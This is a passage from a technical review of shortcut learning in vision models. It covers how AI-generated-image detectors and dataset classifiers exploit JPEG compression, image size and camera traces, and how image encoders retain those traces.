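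Subject matter and colour could plausibly explain the 68.4% accuracy at 32×32 pixels. Torralba's experiments showed that people can name scenes and many objects at that size, and a paragraph about the picture is enough for 66.1% accuracy. Zeng and colleagues' low-pass pictures, which had no colour, gave a similar 70.4%. Missing detail is no longer a cue at either 32×32 or 64×64. The JPEG blocks of a 100-pixel thumbnail would still be between two and three pixels wide at 32×32, so heavy compression could leave traces, but there is no evidence that the networks used them.

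People averaged 45.4%, perhaps mainly because they couldn't learn the proportions of each subject from a few examples. The text classifier beat them by about 20 points using only descriptions of what the pictures showed, but it had far more examples to learn from. When Zeng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o just 120 captions from each collection, it scored 52.9%. Saleknia and Sabokrou found it suspicious that a network with 7,000 weights reached 72.4%, far above the human average, but the caption results weaken that argument.

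The tiny network's score is still hard to explain by subject matter, since a network with 7,000 weights has little capacity to recognise many kinds of object. Average colour isn't enough to explain it either. Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy hardly fell when they cut pictures into 16-pixel squares and shuffled them, which suggests that much of the useful information is local. This could include traces of the pictures' original size, but also foliage, fabric and printed text.

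Liu and He found some evidence that training on this task teaches a network about objects. They froze a network trained to name the three collections and trained a new last layer to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The resulting classifier scored 27.7%, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights. That is poor for an ImageNet classifier, but a network that had learned only to detect enlargement would probably have done worse.

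### Clustering without labels

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose measuring differences in subject matter without training a classifier on the collections' names. They used DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar features to different crops and altered versions of the same picture. They reduced each picture's features to 20 numbers, grouped the pictures into three clusters by similarity, and matched the clusters to the collections to give the highest accuracy.

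The result was 47.0%. The same method reached 81.8% on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, so it can group similar objects. A classifier trained on DINOv2's unchanged features named the right collection 66.9% of the time, and also retraining part of DINOv2 raised this to 85.7%. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ much less in subject matter than the supervised scores suggest.

A low clustering score doesn't establish this, because clustering finds the largest differences between pictures, and these may have nothing to do with the source. For example, three collections could have equal numbers of portraits, landscapes and products, with one collection showing everything in winter, one in summer and one indoors. Clustering would probably group the pictures by subject, so its accuracy at identifying the collection would be about 33%. A trained classifier could name the collection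 almost every time, using only what the pictures show.

In one control, Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp pictures with a program that fills in plausible detail, then compared the results with the originals. Clustering scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, while a classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features scored 76.6%. They present this as evidence that clustering ignores processing traces, but it also shows that clustering can completely miss a difference that the features contain.

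A text classifier reached 66.1% from captions alone, which suggests that the 47.0% result underestimates how much the collections differ in subject matter. The 66.9% from DINOv2's features may be an overestimate, because those features also carry some camera and compression traces.

### An experiment that would separate size from subject

Saleknia and Sabokrou plotted the sizes of the images that all their networks misclassified and found that most fell where the datasets' sizes overlapped. We would expect this if the networks used original image size to identify the dataset, but many of the datasets' images may fall there anyway. Accuracy at each size would be more informative.

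Matching the collections by original picture size would settle whether the network relies on it. Researchers would select equal numbers of pictures from each collection at each exact width and height, so that size alone predicts the collection no better than chance. They would then use these pictures to test the network that had scored 84.7%. If accuracy stayed close to 84.7%, the network would not need original size. If it fell to around 33%, which is chance level, size would explain nearly all of the network's success. Training a new network on the matched pictures would show how well the other differences between collections identify a picture's source.

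The pictures' dimensions have to match exactly. Toufah and colleagues tried to match their mammograms by keeping only those below half a megapixel, but the two groups still had no dimensions in common, and the AUC for telling them apart was 0.98. Web collections overlap much more in dimensions, so exact matches should be easier to find. Even then, a website may have shrunk one 500-pixel photograph from a much larger original, while another came straight from a camera. A high score on matched pictures would rule out stored size as the main cue, but the classifier could still be using traces of earlier processing.

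Matching may also change the mix of subjects, for example by leaving out many of DataComp's small product pictures. To avoid this, a second test could take large pictures from all three collections, make a copy of each that is 100 pixels wide, and run both versions through the usual processing. If the network only needs fine detail, its errors on the small copies should depend on what the pictures show. If it uses original size, it should label more of the small copies as DataComp, whether they are Flickr landscapes or CC portraits. *Fake or JPEG?* found image-size bias in datasets for detecting AI-generated pictures, which is another reason to run this test.

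## Detectors of AI-generated images that learned JPEG compression and image size

Telling AI-generated images from photographs is like naming which of two datasets a picture came from. The two groups come from different sources, so a classifier can succeed by recognising how each source saved its files. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found that detectors trained on a large benchmark had partly learned to recognise JPEG compression and image size. Later audits found similar problems in other tests, some as recent as September 2026.

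### File formats in GenImage

The GenImage benchmark combines ImageNet photographs with roughly as many images from eight generators. The generators took ImageNet's category names or labels as input, so both groups show the same kinds of object. Each generator has its own subset. Researchers usually train a detector on one subset and test it on all eight to see whether it recognises images from generators it wasn't trained on.

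The photographs and generated images differ much more in file format and size than in the objects they show. The photographs are JPEG files of many shapes and sizes, most saved at quality 96. The generated images are square PNG files, a format that loses no information, and are 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels wide, depending on the generator. Grommelt and colleagues found similar differences in compression in five other detection datasets.

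ResNet-50 detectors, each trained on one generator's subset of GenImage, were almost perfect on images from that generator but much worse on images from most others. They tended to do better on generators whose images were similar in size to their training images. This was the first hint that they used size as a cue.

### Compressing the generated images

Grommelt and colleagues then saved the generated test images as JPEGs. Averaged over all pairs of training and test generators, accuracy was only 53.9% at quality 95 and 50.6% at quality 80. Half of the test images are photographs, so a detector that labels every image real scores 50%. The detectors still rarely labeled a photograph as generated, but at quality 95 they missed about nine in ten of the generated images.

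Compressing generated images can't show whether the detectors had learned to treat JPEG traces as a sign of a real photograph, because a second explanation predicts the same errors. Generators leave faint regular patterns in their images, and compression may have erased them. Even compression at quality 95 can do this, since at the highest frequencies it removes brightness patterns fainter than about one grey level. A detector that had learned nothing about JPEG would then find no sign of a generator and classify the image as real.

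### The uncompressed-photograph control

Real photographs have no generator marks for compression to erase, so Grommelt and colleagues used them to test the detector trained on images from Midjourney, a commercial generator. They took 1024×1024 face photographs from the FFHQ collection, which stores them as PNG files, compressed them to different degrees, and gave each version to the detector.

| Version of the photographs | Judged real |
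|---|---|
| PNG, uncompressed | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 99.99% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

Saving the photographs as JPEGs at quality 95, a change few people would notice, reduced the share that the detector wrongly classified as generated from 19.55% to 5.16%. Compression did not change the faces or the image dimensions, and real photographs contain no generator artifacts for it to remove, so the detector must have treated the effects of compression as evidence that a picture was real.

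The detector still recognised four in five of the uncompressed photographs as real, even though they had the same format and dimensions as Midjourney's images, so it wasn't relying on compression alone. The control doesn't show how much of the accuracy lost on generated images came from the detector's learned response to compression and how much came from compression erasing traces left by the generator.

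In a second experiment, Grommelt and colleagues trained new detectors using only photographs saved at quality 96 and generated images compressed to the same quality. The table compares their accuracy with that of the original detectors, again averaged over all pairs of generators.

| Quality of the test images | Original training | Compression matched in training |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
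| 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

The new detectors did better than the original ones at every JPEG quality, so the compressed images still contained useful differences that the original detectors didn't use. But the new detectors also got worse as compression increased. Strong compression probably does erase marks left by the generator, although the new detectors may also have got worse because they were trained only on images at quality 96.

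### The image-size test

ResNet-50 received every picture at 224×224 pixels, but resizing leaves traces of a picture's original size, as it did in the dataset-naming experiments. A typical ImageNet photograph is about 450 pixels wide and shrinks by half, while an image from the generator BigGAN is 128 pixels wide and grows by three quarters.

If a detector uses size, it should make more mistakes on photographs about as large as the generated images in its training set. Grommelt and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs not used to train the detectors. They used the detectors trained on matched compression, because the original ones identified almost every photograph by its JPEG traces, whatever its size.

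| Detector trained on | Generated image width | Resizing to 224 pixels | Photographs it misjudged most |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 128 pixels | Enlarged 1.75 times | Very small, with one side of 100–150 pixels |
| ADM | 256 pixels | Shrunk 1.1 times | Close to 256 pixels or slightly larger |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 pixels | Shrunk 2.3 times | No clear pattern |
| Midjourney | 1,024 pixels | Shrunk 4.6 times | Large |

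The errors followed the size of the generated images in three of the four cases. The exception was the Stable Diffusion subset, where size was a poor cue because the generated images are about as large as most ImageNet photographs.

This evidence is weaker than that from the compression control because each size group contained different photographs. Very small photographs may be blurrier or show simpler scenes, and some groups contained few pictures. Resizing the same photographs to several sizes would have been a cleaner test. Still, poor photograph quality can't easily explain why one detector failed on the smallest pictures and another on the largest.

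### Training on matched images

Grommelt and colleagues next built a training set in which neither compression nor size indicated whether an image was generated. They kept only photographs saved at JPEG quality 96 whose height and width were both between 450 and 550 pixels. They added equal numbers of images from the three generators that produce 512×512 pictures, and compressed these at quality 96 too. Each ImageNet category had as many photographs as generated images. They cropped every picture to its central 450×450 pixels and resized the crop to 224×224, so that both groups shrank by the same factor.

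This reduced the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000, but the detectors became much better at recognising images from the eight generators. The table gives average accuracy for ResNet-50 and for Swin-T, a vision transformer.

| Generator used in training | ResNet-50, original | ResNet-50, matched | Swin-T, original | Swin-T, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.2% | 83.9% | 74.1% | 85.9% |
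| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.3% | 83.4% | 74.9% | 86.8% |
| Wukong | 71.6% | 80.9% | 73.2% | 84.8% |
| Average | 71.7% | 82.7% | 74.1% | 85.8% |

The average gain was 11.06 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 11.74 for Swin-T, and the gain for one pair of generators was 41 points. Accuracy fell by about 7 points when a detector trained on Stable Diffusion was tested on images from Wukong, evidently because images from the two generators are the same size and this had raised the original score.

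The gain is surprising because all eight subsets have the same difference in file format. A detector that sorted JPEGs from PNGs would have scored nearly 100% on every generator, so the original detectors can't have learned that rule. Grommelt and colleagues suggest two reasons why removing the compression cue helped. The detectors may have had to learn marks that also survive other processing. Alternatively, the original detectors may have learned to tell genuine JPEG artefacts from one generator's imitations, because some generators learn to imitate the artefacts in their training pictures. That distinction doesn't carry over well to another generator.

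Matching compression alone improved accuracy across generators only slightly, so much of the gain probably came from matching image size. The test procedure also changed. For the new detectors, every PNG was compressed as a JPEG at quality 96, and images were cropped before resizing. The 11-point gain therefore measures the combined effect of matched training and matched processing.

### Different photographs, different scores

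A published detector's score can depend heavily on which photographs serve as the real examples. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) tested ten detectors with photographs from six collections. One detector, DIRE, measures how closely a diffusion model reconstructs a picture. Its average AUC was at least 0.997 with photographs from COCO, ImageNet and LAION, which are JPEGs. With two uncompressed collections, FFHQ and RAISE, its averages were 0.397 and 0.455, worse than guessing.

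The generators differed between some of these tests, but the contrast also appears when the generator is the same. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, DIRE's AUC was 0.999 against COCO photographs and 0.376 against RAISE. Compression is a likely cause, but it can't be the only one, because the average AUC was 0.534 on LSUN, which, like COCO, is a collection of JPEGs.

In *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*, Duan (2025) deliberately produced the compression shortcut. The study replicated a method that trains a detector on photographs and copies of them reconstructed by an image generator's autoencoder, the part that turns an internal code into pixels. Each photograph and its copy show the same scene, so the detector can't use subject matter to tell them apart. Duan trained one detector this way and another, called A, on JPEG-compressed photographs and uncompressed copies. The table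 shows how often each detector was right.

| Test images | Ordinary detector | Detector A |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92.1% | 26.6% |
| Photographs, JPEG-compressed | 97.5% | 83.1% |
| Generated images | 99.3% | 100% |
| Generated images, JPEG-compressed | 3.2% | 21% |

Both detectors failed on compressed generated images, and the ordinary one did worse. Tests on photographs showed that detector A had learned the compression shortcut, because compressing them tripled the share that A called real but barely changed the ordinary detector's answers. The ordinary detector probably failed on generated images because compression hid the autoencoder's marks, and Duan's frequency plots show those marks disappearing. Results on generated images alone therefore can't show which detector relies more on compression, and Grommelt and colleagues designed their control to resolve this ambiguity.

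### When compression seems to improve detection

Some detectors need no training on real and generated images, so they can't learn a dataset's file formats, but a benchmark can still give misleading results for them. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, June 2026) tested several of these detectors on 800 photographs and 700 generated images from GenImage. One detector passes an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and uses another network, AlexNet, to measure how much the image changes. Generated images usually change less.

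This detector's AUC rose from 0.740 on the original files to 0.762 after Zhou and Wang compressed them all to quality 50. Destroying information is unlikely to have helped in itself. Zhou and Wang point out that the photographs were already JPEGs, so compressing them again initially affected them less than it affected the generated PNGs.

Zhou and Wang then saved every image at quality 95 before compressing it further. Overall AUC rose from 0.749 to 0.760, half the earlier increase. Almost all of this rise came from BigGAN, whose AUC went from 0.879 to 0.979, while changes for the other generators partly cancelled each other out. The researchers attribute BigGAN's increase to how compression affects its small images after enlargement.

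Resizing affected the results even more than compression did. A version of the detector that measured the change with a different network, VGG-16, had an AUC of 0.911 for BigGAN when the software resized every picture to 512 pixels on its shorter side, but only 0.528 without resizing. A 128-pixel image enlarged fourfold is very smooth, and an autoencoder can easily reproduce smooth pictures, so much of the 0.911 score may reflect the image's original size.

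### A corpus that looked matched

The real and generated images in a collection can differ in compression even if all are JPEGs of the same size. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, September 2026) evaluated a combination of three detectors on 1,000 FFHQ photographs and 1,000 StyleGAN faces, all 1024×1024 JPEGs. A reviewer's question prompted the researchers to check the quantisation tables, the lists of rounding steps that every JPEG file stores in its header.

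Among the 250 pictures checked from each half of the dataset, all the photographs had the same JPEG quantization tables and all the generated faces had a different set, so a program could sort them without reading any pixels. The quantization steps added up to 1,483 for the photographs and 375 for the generated faces. These totals exactly match the standard brightness and colour tables at quality 92 and quality 98, respectively.

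The best individual detector had an AUC of 0.996 on these faces but 0.456 on a second collection of 80 screenshots, a result too uncertain to distinguish from guessing. It may have failed on the screenshots because they were a new kind of picture or because they lacked the difference in compression. Singh and colleagues say that re-encoding both halves of the face collection identically and scoring them again would show which explanation is right, but they had not done this.

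Their error analysis can't answer the question either. The images the combined system misclassified were more heavily compressed than the others, but 66 of the 106 were real photographs, which were already more heavily compressed than the generated images.

### Separate networks for each level of degradation

If format traces were the only difference between photographs and generated images, degrading both groups strongly enough should make them indistinguishable. Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, tested how much degradation was needed. They applied each kind and strength of degradation to both groups and trained a new network from scratch each time.

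For the GenImage experiments in this October 2026 study, the photographs were first cropped to squares, and all pictures were resized to 256×256 and saved as PNG files. The table gives accuracy on new pictures. Guessing would give 50%.

| Degradation | Wukong | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to 16×16 | 90.9% | 91.1% | 89.7% | 78.4% |
| Shrunk to 4×4 | 81.1% | 80.9% | 80.2% | 69.1% |
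| Shrunk to 1×1 | 66.7% | 68.6% | 67.8% | 58.7% |
| Blur, σ = 10 | 91.4% | 91.1% | 89.9% | 81.2% |
| Blur, σ = 40 | 83.9% | 82.4% | 81.2% | 70.3% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 96.6% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 92.7% |
| JPEG, quality 5 | 92.6% | 75.9% | 91.1% | 84.3% |

Some of the individual figures are unreliable. At JPEG quality 5, the figures for two closely related versions of Stable Diffusion differ by 15 points, probably more because of how the networks trained than because of the images.

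Rafi and colleagues conclude that generated images differ from real ones at every level, from fine patterns to the arrangement of the whole picture. The 16×16 and 4×4 results do show that much of the difference is coarse. Pictures that small can't hold the fine regular patterns that generators leave, and faint resizing traces are unlikely to produce 80% accuracy at 4×4.

But coarse differences between ImageNet's photographs and a generator's pictures of the same categories may reflect lighting, background or style rather than the generator's mistakes. Accuracy was as high as 68.6% with 1×1 pictures, which contain only an average colour. Average colour also helped networks distinguish between collections of ordinary web photographs.

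The experiments with faces partly avoid this problem, because the generators had trained on the same FFHQ photographs that served as real examples. Accuracy at 1×1 was between 52.6% and 57.0%, close to guessing. It rose to 58–69% at 4×4 and 74–92% at 16×16. Coarse differences between real and generated images therefore remain even when the generator has trained on the real examples, but at the lowest resolutions they are smaller than in GenImage.

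The downsampling results are a better guide than the blur results to what coarse structure contains. In an experiment with 64×64 faces, one network's accuracy rose from 91.7% at σ = 10 to 96.2% at σ = 30, although stronger blurring can't add information. At σ = 30, a single light-dark cycle across such a picture keeps about 1% of its contrast. The software may have cut off the blur's averaging window too early, or kept differences smaller than one grey level, which a saved picture would lose.

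None of these networks shows what a detector trained on full-size images relies on. Rafi and colleagues' common processing also leaves some traces of the images' history in the larger pictures. It shrinks a typical photograph by a factor of about 1.5, a Stable Diffusion image by 2 and a Midjourney image by 4. As a control, they trained networks to separate two random halves of the real photographs. This can reveal a fault in the training procedure, but not a difference in history between real and generated images, because both halves have the same history.

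### How to match compression and size

The safest method is to select pictures that already match in compression and size, and to change them as little as possible. Researchers keep photographs with one set of JPEG quantisation tables and a narrow range of sizes, then compress generated images of the same size with those tables. They crop and resize both groups identically and remove metadata. If too few photographs match, they can re-encode everything. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) takes this second approach, passing all images through the same software with byte-identical quantisation tables.

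A simple check is to train a classifier on file properties alone. Rafi and colleagues did this for their crops of eyes, noses and other parts of faces, using file size, dimensions and the mean and spread of each colour, and accuracy was at most 55%. The same check would have revealed the problem in Singh and colleagues' face images if it had included the quantisation tables.

Saving real and generated images at the same JPEG quality doesn't remove the traces of earlier compression. If a photograph was first saved at quality 75 and researchers save it again at quality 96, the gaps that the first save left between coefficient values survive. A generated image compressed only once, at quality 96, lacks those gaps, so a network can still distinguish the two files even though their headers are identical.

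Random compression during training, a common way to make detectors more robust, has the same weakness. Grommelt and colleagues note that it compresses the photographs a second time but the generated images only once.

A lower final quality hides more of an image's compression history. At quality 60, the rounding step for 4-pixel stripes is 19, and both images can have the values 0, 19, 38, 57 and 76, though not equally often. But the lower quality also removes more of the generator's own marks. Matching also can't remove other differences between the sources. Grommelt and colleagues mention the style of the photographs a generator learned from and the invisible watermarks some generators add.

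Matching image sizes can introduce a new difference between photographs and generated images. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, assembled 253,200 pictures, half of them photographs and half from 26 recent generators. Both halves have the same eight sizes, and all pictures are JPEGs saved at quality 100 without metadata. The generators produced their images at the final size, whereas Ding and colleagues cropped and resized the photographs to fit. A detector could therefore recognize the photographs by traces of resizing. It could also use traces of earlier compression, which quality 100 hides less than lower settings do because its rounding steps are the smallest.

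Ding and colleagues tested 15 published detectors on this collection without retraining. Most scored close to 50%, and 11 of them missed at least 88% of the generated images while recognising over 90% of the photographs. Detectors that had learned to treat JPEG traces as a sign of a photograph would behave this way when every picture is a JPEG. But the detectors had also been trained on images from older generators, which is the explanation Ding and colleagues favour. Testing the detectors on the generated images before JPEG compression would help decide between these explanations.

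Ding and colleagues trained their own detector on a small part of the collection, and it reached 88.5% accuracy. When they blurred the test pictures, its accuracy fell to about 60% at σ = 1 and nearly to chance at σ = 2. Rafi and colleagues' retrained networks still scored 81–91% at σ = 10. The collections and networks differ, but the contrast suggests that Ding and colleagues' detector depended on fine detail even though coarse differences might have been available.

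Since no matching procedure removes every trace, researchers also need to re-encode test images and measure how a trained detector's scores change. *BIAS-ID* (2026) provides a framework for this that tests photographs and generated images separately. B-Free, a detector trained with several measures against dataset bias, gave stable scores at low and moderate JPEG compression. Three others reacted more strongly to WebP, a newer web format, than to JPEG, perhaps because they were not trained on it. A detector with stable scores under JPEG compression can therefore still give a different result when a website converts the picture to another format.

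## Camera and compression traces in general-purpose image encoders

Developers now usually build an image classifier on an existing image encoder, a network already trained on millions or billions of pictures, rather than train one from scratch. The encoder turns each picture into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. Developers freeze the encoder's weights and train a small classifier, often a single layer, on the embeddings. The same encoder can then serve a flower classifier, a search engine and a detector of AI-generated images.

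If saving a photograph at a different JPEG quality changes its embedding, every classifier built on the encoder receives the changed embedding. Whether this alters a classifier's predictions depends on how much weight it gives to the affected numbers, so finding a trace in an embedding doesn't show that the trace changes predictions. Nor does it show that the encoder learned the trace because it correlated with the labels in the training data.

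### Reading the traces from frozen encoders

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 encoders. Of these, 24 were trained to match pictures with text, as OpenAI's CLIP was, and 11 were trained to name ImageNet's categories. The other 12, like DINOv2, were self-supervised. They learned without labels, mostly by matching altered versions of the same picture.

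The researchers processed photographs from ImageNet and iNaturalist in known ways, then trained a linear classifier (a single layer of weights) to identify the processing from each photograph's embedding.

| Property | Options | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, each with or without chroma subsampling | 16.7% |
| Sharpening | None or one of two strengths | 33.3% |
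| Resizing | Original size, half or double | 33.3% |
| Interpolation | Four methods, with a size change of up to 20% | 25% |

On ImageNet, the classifier identified the JPEG setting, sharpening and resizing with over 80% accuracy when it used the best image-text encoders. Accuracy was also high with many of the encoders trained on ImageNet's categories, especially ConvNeXt encoders, and was generally lowest with self-supervised encoders. Interpolation was the hardest property to identify, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above 25%.

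This is strong evidence that the embeddings contain processing traces. The researchers chose each photograph's processing setting at random, so the photograph's content gave no clue to the setting. Most people would also struggle to see the difference between JPEG qualities 85 and 95.

Recovering camera and compression traces from an encoder's features doesn't show that classifiers use them, and the same limit applies to the X-ray networks whose features revealed a patient's race. *What do your logits know?* (2026) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) make the same point about this method in general.

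### Camera settings from a thin frame of pixels

Researchers can re-save a photograph at another JPEG quality but can't change which camera took it, so to study cameras, Ramos and colleagues collected FlickrExif. It contains 356,459 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with the Exif data that cameras write into each file. This data can include the camera's maker and model, the exposure time, the aperture and the ISO speed (how strongly the camera responds to light). The researchers took at most ten photographs per person per month and put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training data or the test data.

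A photograph's content can still indicate the camera settings. A blog post about the study gives the example of night photographs, which people often take at high ISO speeds, so a classifier could predict the ISO speed just by recognising darkness. The researchers therefore covered the central 95% of each picture. On a 224×224 input, this leaves a frame less than three pixels wide, from which the encoders could no longer recognise ImageNet's categories.

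With the mask, a linear classifier could still identify the camera's maker from every image-text encoder more than 20% of the time, and from some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among nine makers. The other camera properties were also predictable well above chance. Accuracy was higher without the mask, so the subject of a photograph also helps to predict the camera.

The masked results are weaker evidence of camera traces than the JPEG results are of compression traces. A frame too thin to show a dog can still show that a picture is dark, or that it is blue along the top and green along the bottom. Darkness alone could help predict ISO speed and exposure time. A scene's colours are less obviously linked to the camera's maker, but makers process colour differently, and those differences would count as a camera trace even though they aren't fine detail.

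An earlier version of the study reported near-chance results for the self-supervised encoders. In the current version, the researchers mask each picture after cropping it. The earlier mask covered 90% of the picture's area, or 95% of its width, while the usual crop from 256 to 224 pixels keeps only the central 87.5% of the width. If the software originally cropped after masking, some encoders may have received completely blank pictures. The three groups of encoders are closer together in the revised results.

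### How a shared JPEG setting can swing a vote

Ramos and colleagues tested whether the traces change predictions by using nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a test picture the most common label among the training pictures with the most similar embeddings. Nothing is trained on top of the encoder, so the predicted label depends directly on which embeddings are close together.

Suppose a test picture shows a beagle and was saved at JPEG quality 75. The training set has three pictures of beagles and three of foxhounds, and a classifier labels the test picture by majority vote among its three nearest neighbours. Also suppose that a training picture's similarity to the test picture rises by 0.10 if both have the same JPEG setting.

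| Training picture | Similarity from content alone | All share the setting | Only beagles share it | Only foxhounds share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle A | 0.80 | **0.90** | **0.90** | **0.80** |
| Beagle B | 0.74 | **0.84** | **0.84** | 0.74 |
| Beagle C | 0.70 | 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.70 |
| Foxhound A | 0.78 | **0.88** | 0.78 | **0.88** |
| Foxhound B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.72 | **0.82** |
| Foxhound C | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
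| Vote | | Beagle, 2 to 1 | Beagle, 3 to 0 | Foxhound, 2 to 1 |

The three highest similarities in each column are in bold. The columns differ only in the JPEG settings of the training pictures, yet the predicted breed changes from beagle to foxhound.

The example also shows why degrading all the test pictures in the same way can hide the effect. If every training picture was saved at quality 95 and the test picture at 75, no training picture gets the extra 0.10. The similarities are then those in the first column of numbers, and beagle wins by 2 to 1, as it does when all the pictures share a setting. Adding the same amount to every similarity, or to none, doesn't change their order. Most robustness tests, including ImageNet-C, degrade all the test pictures and leave the training pictures unchanged, so they can miss a strong response to JPEG settings.

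Ramos and colleagues ran these comparisons on ImageNet and iNaturalist with all 47 encoders. Accuracy was usually only slightly lower when the training pictures all had a different setting from the test picture than when they all shared its setting, and it was similar when their settings were random. But for the more sensitive encoders, accuracy rose when only the correct class shared the test picture's setting and fell when only the wrong classes did.

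Ramos and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a single test picture and an image-text ConvNeXt, one of the most sensitive encoders. When all the pictures had the same JPEG setting, four of the test picture's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the correct class. That number rose to eight when only the correct class shared the test picture's setting, and fell to two when only the wrong classes did.

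JPEG compression had the largest effect across the encoders, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made little difference. Image-text encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised encoders the least, which matches how easily the linear classifiers had detected the traces.

The evidence that traces can change predictions is strong, because the encoder and the content of the pictures stayed the same. How often this happens in practice is much less certain. The researchers built a separate training set for each test picture, using that picture's correct label to decide which training pictures got which setting. They describe these arrangements as extreme. Random settings, which they consider more realistic, reduced accuracy only slightly.

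Nearest-neighbour classification may also exaggerate the problem. It compares whole embeddings, including the numbers that carry the trace. A trained layer can give those numbers almost no weight if the trace doesn't help with the task. But if the trace correlates with the labels in the new training set, as JPEG compression did for the detectors of AI-generated images, training will tend to give them more weight.

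### The same scene through a phone and an older camera

Ramos and colleagues also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, to make a dataset called PairCams. They took both pictures from the same angle, without flash and with automatic exposure. Most of the phones dated from 2018 or later, and the other cameras from 2004 to 2014.

The task was to match a photograph to a second photograph of the same subject, taken with the other kind of device, among pictures of other subjects. Those other pictures came from the same kind of device as the second photograph in one version of the test, and from the same kind as the first in the other version. An encoder that responded only to the subject would perform equally well in both versions.

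Every encoder did worse in the second version than in the first. One went from finding the right partner almost every time to finding it less than 85% of the time. The drop was again largest for image-text encoders. A picture of something else, taken with the right kind of device, could therefore be closer to the starting photograph than a picture of the same thing.

This is better evidence about cameras than the masked Flickr photographs provide, because the two pictures in each pair show the same subject, but it doesn't show which difference between the devices mattered. Phones and older cameras differ in sensor noise, sharpening, colour, contrast and how much of the background is in focus. Some of those differences would remain after a strong blur, so the result doesn't establish that the encoders relied on fine detail. Blurring both photographs in each pair and repeating the search would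 help to show whether they did.

### How weak the link is between JPEG settings and ImageNet's categories

A 2026 follow-up study proposed that encoders trained to recognise objects retain compression traces because the traces correlated with the labels during training, which made them useful shortcuts.

The researchers first measured how closely JPEG settings and categories go together in two versions of ImageNet. They used Cramér's V, a measure of association between two sets of labels:

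V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1))).

Here n is the number of pictures, and k is the smaller of the number of categories and the number of JPEG settings. To get χ², one counts the pictures with each combination of category and setting, subtracts the count expected if the two were unrelated, squares the difference, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. V is 0 if category and setting are unrelated. If there are fewer settings than categories, V is 1 when all the pictures in each category have the same setting.

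V was 0.047 in one version of ImageNet and 0.067 in the other, both weak associations. In a dataset with equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, where half of all the pictures were saved at quality 75 and half at 95, V would be the difference between the share of cat pictures and the share of dog pictures saved at quality 75. A V of 0.047 would mean that about 52.4% of the cat pictures and 47.6% of the dog pictures were saved at that quality.

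Even these low values may partly reflect chance. In a collection the size of the standard ImageNet training set, random variation in the counts would give an uncorrected V of about 0.028 even if settings and categories were unrelated.

### Strengthening the link in steps

The researchers next trained networks on versions of ImageNet in which they controlled how closely JPEG settings matched image categories. They assigned each category one of 22 settings (11 quality levels between 75 and 95, each with and without chroma subsampling). They applied that setting to a fixed share of the category's images and random settings to the rest. Across the versions, the share rose in steps from 0 to 100%.

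If the settings are spread evenly over the categories, V in this design equals the share of each category's pictures that are given the setting assigned to that category. ImageNet's natural link of 0.047 is therefore about as strong as the link created when that share is 4.7%. Most of the training runs used far stronger links.

As the link between JPEG settings and object categories grew stronger, a linear classifier could better identify the JPEG setting from the trained network's features, and the network's object recognition suffered more when the usual pairing changed. ResNet-50 and two vision transformers showed the same pattern. When the link was at 100%, the features of two example categories were almost completely mixed together, while pictures with different JPEG settings formed separate groups.

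The follow-up also examined the layers of ResNet-50. The early layers contained plenty of information about the JPEG setting whether or not the link was strong. After the third of the five blocks, this information began to fade in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but continued to grow in the one trained with a strong link. This difference helps to distinguish a leftover trace from a useful one. Edge-detecting filters respond to compression anyway, but training is unlikely to preserve that response up to the last layers unless it helps to predict the label.

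These experiments are strong evidence that a link between traces and labels can make a network rely on the traces, because every run used the same photographs and labels. However, traces of the photographs' earlier JPEG compression can survive re-saving, so even the version with a 0% share may have kept some of the natural link.

A network trained on images whose JPEG compression was strongly linked to their categories also became more sensitive to resizing, although the researchers had not linked resizing to the categories. Apparently, the network had learned to use faint pixel-level patterns in general.

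In another set of runs, the researchers gave a fixed setting to every picture in some categories and random settings to those in the rest. This seemed to affect the networks more than giving a fixed setting to the same share of pictures in every category. Part of the reason may be that the link between setting and category is stronger. V is √0.5, or 0.71, when half the categories have a fixed setting, compared with 0.5 when half the pictures in every category have one.

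### Camera settings in LAION, and two awkward results

Most image-text encoders learn from captions rather than a fixed list of categories. To test whether the same explanation applies to them, the researchers selected three subsets of Re-LAION-2B, a large public collection of captioned web pictures, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. The link between topic and camera settings was stronger in one subset than in the baseline subset, and weaker in the other.

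They then trained encoders on each subset using CLIP's method. The stronger the link, the less well the encoders recognised objects and the more camera traces disturbed their predictions. This pattern held for three network designs.

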